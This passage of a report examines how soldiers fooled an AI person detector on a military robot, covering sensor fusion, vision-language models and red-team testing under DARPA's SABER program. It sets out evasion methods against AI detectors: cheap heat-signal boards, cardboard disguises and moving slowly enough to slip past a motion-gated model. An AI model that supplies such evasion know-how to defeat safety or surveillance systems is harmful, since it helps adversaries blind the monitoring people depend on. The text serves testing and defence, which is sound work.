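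Shared training data can also make sensors fail together. In the rescue robot experiment, extra sensors did not help detectors that had never trained on people lying down. In discussing the fatal Uber crash, RAND noted that majority voting does not help when most of the sensors are wrong.

For these reasons, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) recommends testing the combined system instead of each sensor alone. A buyer who knew only that each of two sensors caught 70 percent of intruders couldn't tell whether together they caught 91 percent or 75 percent.

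Combining sensors can also create a new weakness. At night, a well-designed system gives more weight to thermal images because the ordinary camera shows little. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on driverless cars, warns that a false heat signal can then determine the result on its own. In one trial it describes, boards fitted with small bulbs, costing about $5, lowered an infrared pedestrian detector's average precision by 34.5 percent. The software therefore needs to estimate how reliable each sensor is at each moment, so that it doesn't trust a strong thermal signal merely because the ordinary camera is dark.

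A camera is best paired with a sensor that relies on different physics. Radar passes through cardboard, reflects off the people inside, and measures how fast they are approaching. It would probably have detected the two Marines in the box, provided its software did not dismiss them as clutter. Radar also works in darkness, but Sandia's experience on a rainy day shows why few people would want to rely on its unfiltered alarms.

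A microphone is another possible remedy, since Root remembered hearing the Marines giggle in the box. In open air, sound falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A giggle of 60 decibels at one meter would be about 40 at ten meters and 30 at 30 meters, before counting what the cardboard absorbs. Thirty decibels is roughly the level of a quiet night in the country and well below a busy street. In a quiet place, a microphone might therefore have detected the pair near the end of their approach, but it could not have detected them at 300 meters, and it would have missed quieter Marines altogether.

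*Fusion of Heterogenous Sensor Data in Border Surveillance* describes sound as an occasional aid in current security systems, used to detect loud, specific events such as breaking glass. A squad's robot would also have to distinguish hostile voices from the squad's own.

Extra sensors add weight and cost. A thermal camera costs at least six times as much as a color one, according to Lohani and colleagues, while a near-infrared camera, which needs its own lamp, costs 1.5 to 2 times as much. Someone also has to align the sensors and write software that matches each radar echo to a shape in the picture. The alignment may not last on a robot that bounces over rough ground.

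### Models that reason about video

Vision-language models take images or video along with text and respond in text. They are trained on enormous collections of images and descriptions, which gives them a broader basis than a person detector has for recognizing that trees don't walk. An operator could ask such a model to report anything strange, or anything that has come closer, without listing every disguise.

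The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably recognize a walking fir tree from a few frames taken at close range. The box would be harder, because a model would need frames far enough apart to show that the box had moved.

Most published tests of this ability use video of crimes and accidents. *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025) examines how the level of detail in a model's instructions affects its performance on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of event, including arrests, road accidents and explosions. These events are violent or sudden, and a model may recognize them because it has encountered many similar scenes. Good results on UCF-Crime are therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a box moving slowly forward at a quarter of a meter per second.

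The instructions given to a model are also hard to get right. Telling it to look for people hiding under boxes would probably work well against boxes, but only someone who had already thought of that trick would write the instruction. A general instruction such as "Report anything unusual" covers more tricks, but leaves it up to the model whether a delivery left in the road counts as unusual.

Computing power is a more immediate obstacle. *MemoVAD* (2026) describes vision-language models as too slow and demanding to run on the small computers attached to cameras. Its system does most of the processing with a light detector on the device, which also keeps track of earlier frames. The system sends only selected cases to a large model in the cloud, and stores the answers so that the device can handle similar scenes by itself. On UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes, it did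 better than earlier methods while sending much less data.

A squad's robot may have no connection to the cloud, or may have to stop transmitting so that the enemy can't locate it. It would then have to run the large model on its own hardware. A model with seven billion adjustable values needs 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per value, or 3.5 gigabytes if engineers compress each value to half a byte. Compact graphics processors can hold that much, but they use battery power and run the model more slowly than a data center would.

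Slow answers matter less when the person approaches slowly. Suppose a model on the robot needs ten seconds to examine each clip. Someone hidden under a box and moving at a quarter of a meter per second takes 200 seconds to cover the last 50 meters, so the model has 20 chances to detect them. It has five chances if someone disguised as a tree walks at one meter per second. It has only one if someone sprints at five meters per second, but an ordinary person detector should catch a sprinter.

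Examining every clip would also produce too many false alarms. At one clip every ten seconds, the model gives 8,640 answers a day, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about nine false alarms a day, compared with the one a day that nuclear plants aim for. If a motion detector runs first and passes on only the 200 or so moving objects a day from the earlier example, the same error rate produces one false alarm every five days. Using simple software to decide when to run a model that needs more computation also saves battery power. *Cerberus* (2025) uses a cascade of vision-language models to analyze video in real time.

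For a robot parked in a traffic circle, this combination looks like the most promising defense against the box and the tree. Its weak point is the motion detector, because the large model receives only the objects that the motion detector has detected. Marines who knew this might evade the system by moving their box very slowly.

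## Using friendly troops to test military AI

Engineers can't list every way to sneak past a robot, but they can ask people to try sneaking past it. A red team is a friendly group that attacks or deceives a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The eight Marines did this job, although they weren't called a red team.

### The seventh day as a test

The contest had several strengths as a test. Its results were clear because a Marine either reached the robot without setting off an alert or didn't. As far as anyone has reported, the Marines could use any tactic they liked, so the test wasn't limited to weaknesses the engineers already suspected. The Marines also wanted to win, enough that some somersaulted for 300 meters.

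In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies later recommended that the Air Force research much the same kind of test. The first situation on its list for red teams to study is an enemy who relies on camouflage and concealment and never breaks into the computers. The committee also found that defenses designed against known attacks don't work against novel ones, which is a good reason to let a red team improvise. But it considered break-ins the more likely danger overall.

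The contest was much weaker as a measurement. The account of it includes no results for people walking normally, no count of false alarms, no log of the detector's scores, and no mention of a second round after retraining.

### DARPA's red team for battlefield AI

In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program that developed defenses and public software for testing them. GARD has since ended, and its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack.

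According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the agency started the new program because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could look inside the model. The program's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, makes the stronger claim that such attacks, meaning computed patterns, corrupted training data and the theft of models, "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings." The Marines' tricks don't contradict this, because the Marines computed nothing and the traffic circle was a friendly test. The lack of demonstrations doesn't mean that the attacks would fail.

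SABER's plan covers 24 months. The program manager, Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, described four stages in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

| Stage | Planned length | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 months | Plan the experiments |
| First exercise | 9 months | Attack a self-driving ground vehicle |
| Second exercise | 9 months | Attack a drone |
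| Wrap-up | 2 months | Record the methods that worked |

Each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The first sets a baseline that the red team then has to improve on.

The ground vehicle comes from RACER, DARPA's program for self-driving off-road vehicles. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it carries color cameras and lidar, while the drone carries visible and thermal cameras. When a prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA answered that the red team would need to consider effects on several. Each experiment lasts at least seven days, about as long as the Marines spent with their robot.

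DARPA also plans to vary what the attackers know, and lists four levels of access: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. Gray-box access normally means partial knowledge of a model. DARPA's answers don't define hidden-box access, but it presumably means even less knowledge than black-box. Running the same attack at all four levels would show how well secrecy protects a real vehicle. RAND's experiment with tiny digital pictures suggested that secrecy helps little.

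Bastian told SIGNAL that people had focused too much on the model itself, when an enemy could also tamper with the surroundings, sensors or data links. A SABER team can therefore combine printed patterns with hacking or jamming, as long as the result affects the AI.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the formula by which DARPA will score the red team:

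R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The three weights, written θ, add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. The targets for the three later experiments are 10, 20 and 40 percent above the baseline.

Because time and cost count, a crude trick can score higher than a sophisticated one. In an invented example, a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometers an hour and the three terms have equal weight. A computed pattern slows the vehicle to 8 kilometers an hour, so P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5, R is about 2.1. Cardboard boxes that the vehicle misclassifies as rocks slow it only to 14 kilometers an hour, so P is 0.7, but they take hardly any time or money. With T and C at 0.05, R is about 3.8. A team scored this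 way therefore has good reason to try cardboard first.

SABER still won't repeat the Marines' test. In the ground exercise, the red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed, and nobody scores whether the vehicle notices people. The drone exercise comes closer because it includes reconnaissance missions. The red team will tell the vehicle's developers what it found, but DARPA has left funding for repairs out of the program.

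DARPA planned to start the program in early November 2025. In February 2026 it announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The program therefore appears to be running behind its original schedule.

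No exercise results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Their absence is weak evidence about how the exercises have gone, because participants need security clearances and DARPA has to approve anything they publish.

### How to repeat the Marines' test

In a sound repeat of the test, the robot's owners would first freeze the software and the threshold so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results. They would also decide what counts as a detection. An alert when the intruder is two meters away is of little use to a squad, so the rule might require one at 50 meters or more. The National Academies committee noted that the best setting depends on the job. For surveillance, the system should find as many targets as possible, even if that means more false alarms, while aiming a weapon requires very few mistakes.

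In the first phase, testers would look for weaknesses. A group of soldiers who had never seen the robot would get the same goal as the Marines and a day to try anything. A second group, who had spent a week around the robot, would then attempt the same task, and a third could have a copy of the detector on a laptop. Comparing the three groups would show how much the original Marines' success depended on their six days of familiarity with the robot.

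The second phase would measure the weaknesses found in the first. Many people would try each successful tactic, with ordinary walkers mixed in at random. Ideally, each person would walk on one run and use a tactic on another, so that differences in height or uniform affected both results equally. If the robot detected 28 of 30 walkers but only 5 of 30 people doing somersaults, the somersaults would account for most of the misses. If it detected only 6 of the 30 walkers, it would be bad at detecting people in general.

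The testers would also need to include empty boxes, real trees, dogs and long periods when nothing happens. Otherwise, a robot that constantly raised the alarm would get a perfect score. A Marine could watch the same camera feed without knowing when anyone was coming, which would test the book's claim that a human would have seen through the tricks.

The developers would then retrain the detector on the new footage and test it on two new groups of people, one repeating the known tactics and the other free to invent its own.

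| Known tactics after retraining | Fresh team's tactics | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly caught | Mostly caught | The detector improved broadly, or the fresh team lacked ideas |
| Mostly caught | Mostly missed | The repair covers little beyond the tricks in the new footage |
| Mostly missed | Mostly missed | More footage of this kind doesn't help, as with a closed box in single images |

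Keeping the raw sensor data from every run would let engineers test later versions of the software against the same approaches. Recordings can't replace a live team, though, because the people in them don't change their plans when the software improves.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95 percent confident that the robot detects more than 90 percent of people using a given tactic. A robot that detects exactly 90 percent will catch *n* people in a row with a probability of 0.9ⁿ. The buyer needs enough attempts to push that probability down to 5 percent:

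0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the robot's detection rate is above 90 percent therefore takes 29 attempts without a miss. A robot with a detection rate of exactly 90 percent would have a 5.2 percent chance of a perfect record after 28 attempts and a 4.7 percent chance after 29. Showing a rate above 95 percent takes 59 attempts without a miss, and showing a rate above 99 percent takes 299.

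A test that allows no misses is short, but it rejects many good robots. A robot that detects 95 percent of people will get through 29 attempts without a miss less than a quarter of the time. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer but requires more attempts. Passing the test in any row below gives 95 percent confidence that the detection rate exceeds 90 percent.

| Misses allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
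|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

The result applies only to the tactics in the sample. Detecting 29 people who walk toward the robot is no evidence that it would detect someone hiding in a box. Spreading the attempts across several tactics leaves too few for each one. If the robot detects all five attempts at a tactic, the buyer can be 95 percent confident only that it catches more than 55 percent of people using that tactic.

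The attempts also have to be reasonably independent. If one soldier crosses the same road 29 times on the same cloudy afternoon, the test measures only how well the robot detects that soldier in that light. Varying the people, days and directions of approach gives a better estimate of how well it detects people in general.

If false alarms occur at random, testers need three full days without one to show with 95 percent confidence that they average less than one a day.

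None of this takes very long. At the speeds assumed earlier, a 300-meter approach takes five minutes for a walker or someone disguised as a tree, 10 for someone doing somersaults and 20 for people under a box. Running each of the four 29 times takes a little over 19 hours, which fits into a week even with long rests between the somersault runs.

The fresh team's efforts are a buyer's only evidence of how the robot would handle tactics nobody has thought of. If the team invents ten quite different tricks and the robot catches all ten, then by the same formula it would probably catch at least 74 percent of the tricks such a team tends to invent. Even that figure is only a rough guide, because an enemy's tricks aren't a random sample.

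### Who tests, and how fast

In the United States, the main independent check on new weapons is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. It reports to the secretary of defense and Congress. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests.

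A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires the office to evaluate whether autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under its oversight have met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action," as the National Academies committee quotes it. Soldiers creeping up under a box, as in the Marines' contest, would surely count as adversary action. But the directive concerns weapons, so it might not cover a robot that only warns a squad.

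In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 126 authorized civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, to 30. In a memo, he described the lost functions as redundant or not required by law and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the staff cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures add up to 45 positions at the testing office in January 2026, a slight recovery. The testing office's land and expeditionary warfare section, the one most likely to deal with a robot for infantry squads, went from 19 positions to four and then back up to five. The number of programs the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in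 a year. Some programs had finished testing or been canceled, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop.

GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff told auditors they had more programs than before, some in fields they didn't know. When work stopped on a support contract, they also had trouble getting test data for about two months. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that the audit identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops.

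Hegseth has argued for accepting that risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Troops waiting for useful equipment are also in danger, and a robot that detects only people who are walking may be better than no robot.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 applies the same reasoning to software. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirements except those set by statute. A summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove.

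Hegseth does endorse "continuous test and evaluation" in a companion memo, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). (Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Continuous testing makes sense for software that changes every few months, because a year-long test may examine a version no one uses anymore. It also makes sense against an enemy who keeps changing disguises.

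Even some critics accept much of this case. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, noting that a single security authorization for software can take 12 to 18 months. But they object that waiving a requirement doesn't create the staff, data or methods needed to check whether a system works, and that the Pentagon relies on the sellers' own benchmarks instead. They write mainly about large language models, but the point applies equally to a person detector, because a company that tests its own robot has little incentive to hire people to try to evade it.

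The strongest reason for independent tests is that troops can work around a weakness they know about. A squad that knows a cardboard box can fool the detector can post a sentry to watch for boxes; otherwise, it may not post a sentry at all. For this reason, GAO's auditors worried particularly about *undocumented* shortcomings. A day of adversarial testing adds very little delay, and if the testers start early, the developers can fix what they find while changes are still cheap. In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but according to the letter from Warren's office, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

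Legal testing requirements are weakest for systems on the Pentagon's fast track, the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, the test office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programs. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

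Congress has pushed back somewhat. Its fiscal year 2026 defense law requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its job. The law also authorizes a place to test AI, a team to evaluate it and a body to assign responsibility for overseeing it. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had set up none of the three, although the deadlines had passed.

Outsiders can now see less of the results. By the end of July 2026, the test office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. In late August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation.

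The Pentagon also has an office for the responsible use of AI. In February, three of its ten positions were filled, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In November, the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office but said that the mission and existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

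The operational test office is one of the organizations DARPA hopes will take over the SABER red team's methods, along with US Cyber Command and an Army office for training and simulation. The 24-month program would end in late 2027 at the earliest. Unless the test office has grown by then, it will have few people available to run a red team.
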